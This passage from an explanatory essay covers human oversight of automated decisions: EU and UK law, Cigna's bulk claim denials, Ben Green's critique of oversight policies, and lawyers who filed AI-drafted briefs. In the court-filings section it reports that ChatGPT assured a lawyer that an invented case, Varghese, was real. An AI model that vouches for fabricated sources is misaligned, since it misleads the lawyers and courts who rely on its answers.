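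In a later case, decided in 2025 and involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment actually used her data, and that a formula alone is not enough. An applicant who learns that the agency confused her with someone else can contest that specific error.

### What the newer laws ask of the person

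| Rule | Operative words | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Whoever makes the decision, including a credit agency whose score largely determines it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | Whoever makes the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | The provider that develops the AI system |
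| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "necessary competence, training and authority" | The deployer that uses it |

The British law tightens the definition of human involvement by turning the European guidance into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The law also allows solely automated decisions in more situations, as long as the organisation informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

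California passed a law in 2026 against firing people based solely on an AI's decision. Dismissals raise the same difficulty as loans and insurance claims, because a manager who signs whatever list the software produces takes no more part in the decision than Cigna's medical directors took in theirs.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the conditions in which the person works. These rules cover "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, hiring and dismissal. Article 14, which the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses in *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025), requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people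 with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

This division of duties follows how the work is organised, since a bank can't redesign the software and a developer can't decide how many files a loan officer gets each day. But it leaves a gap, because even if the developer supplies a good display and an override button and the bank appoints a trained employee, she may have only ninety seconds per application. Whether that breaches the law depends on how courts read "effectively" and "necessary support", as neither article sets a minimum time or a detection rate.

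Awareness may also be a weak remedy for automation bias, since training did not help the BCG consultants reject GPT-4's wrong answer. A developer could formally meet the requirement with an on-screen warning that users soon stop reading.

Courts will not test these duties for some time. The EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

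A system like PxDx might escape the AI Act even in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it does not mention the handling of private insurance claims. Its definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is close to how Cigna describes PxDx. The GDPR is older and less detailed, but its Article 22 could be more useful for a bulk denial because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

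### Ben Green's objection

The legal rules assume that a person working under the right conditions will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by making a faulty system appear safe. An agency can then adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend, and blame the employee who was supposed to correct it.

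Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and present evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have a say before the system goes into use.

Cigna is a private company, but its case supports his second criticism well, because the doctors' signatures were part of its legal defence. It is weaker evidence for the first. Medical directors who don't open the files aren't trying to oversee the software, so their speed doesn't show what they would catch if they looked. The Microsoft and Anthropic experiments are more relevant here because the people in them did try, with mixed results.

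His proposal would also have a practical advantage over the word "meaningful", because an insurer could not satisfy it by describing its reviewers' qualifications. The insurer would have to give its doctors some flagged claims that independent experts had already judged, and report how many of the wrong denials they stopped. Doctors spending 1.2 seconds per claim, without the files, would probably stop almost none. But the testing would be expensive, because somebody would have to build a test for every kind of decision and repeat it when the software changes.

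### Someone to challenge

A defender of human sign-off can accept most of this and still want a person's name on the letter, because even a reviewer who catches few errors gives the people affected someone to question, report to a professional board or call as a witness. If the software alone had denied van Terheyden's test, ProPublica would have had no doctor's workload to look up. He suspected that the medical director had not taken much care with his case, and a company spreadsheet with her name on it confirmed this.

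Court filings support the argument even more strongly. Castel could ask LoDuca under oath what he had read before he signed, and LoDuca's answer showed that he had read for style. In the New York case from April, the judge ordered the lawyer to describe how she had drafted her briefs, and treated her evasions as part of the problem. No judge can question ChatGPT this way, and its answers would be unreliable anyway, since it gave an assurance that *Varghese*, an invented case, was real.

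But knowing the name of the person responsible helps only someone with the means to pursue the error. Avianca's lawyers had a paying client, a legal database and a good reason to look up every case, and they found the problem in two weeks. Van Terheyden needed medical knowledge and seven months to recover $350. A second named doctor upheld the first one's mistake before an independent reviewer decided in his favor.

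Most patients don't appeal. If 5% of those behind the 300,000 denials did, as Cigna expected, 285,000 denials stood without anyone looking at them again. ProPublica's later article on the congressional inquiry reported on Cigna's plans under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public insurance for older people. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. That rate doesn't apply to PxDx, because the claims were different and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but it suggests that some of the patients who paid without appealing would have won.

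An insurer could estimate how many of its denials are wrong, including those no patient has challenged, by sending a random sample to an independent doctor who opens each file. Reviewing 1,000 denials at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which is more time than Cigna's doctors spent on all 300,000.
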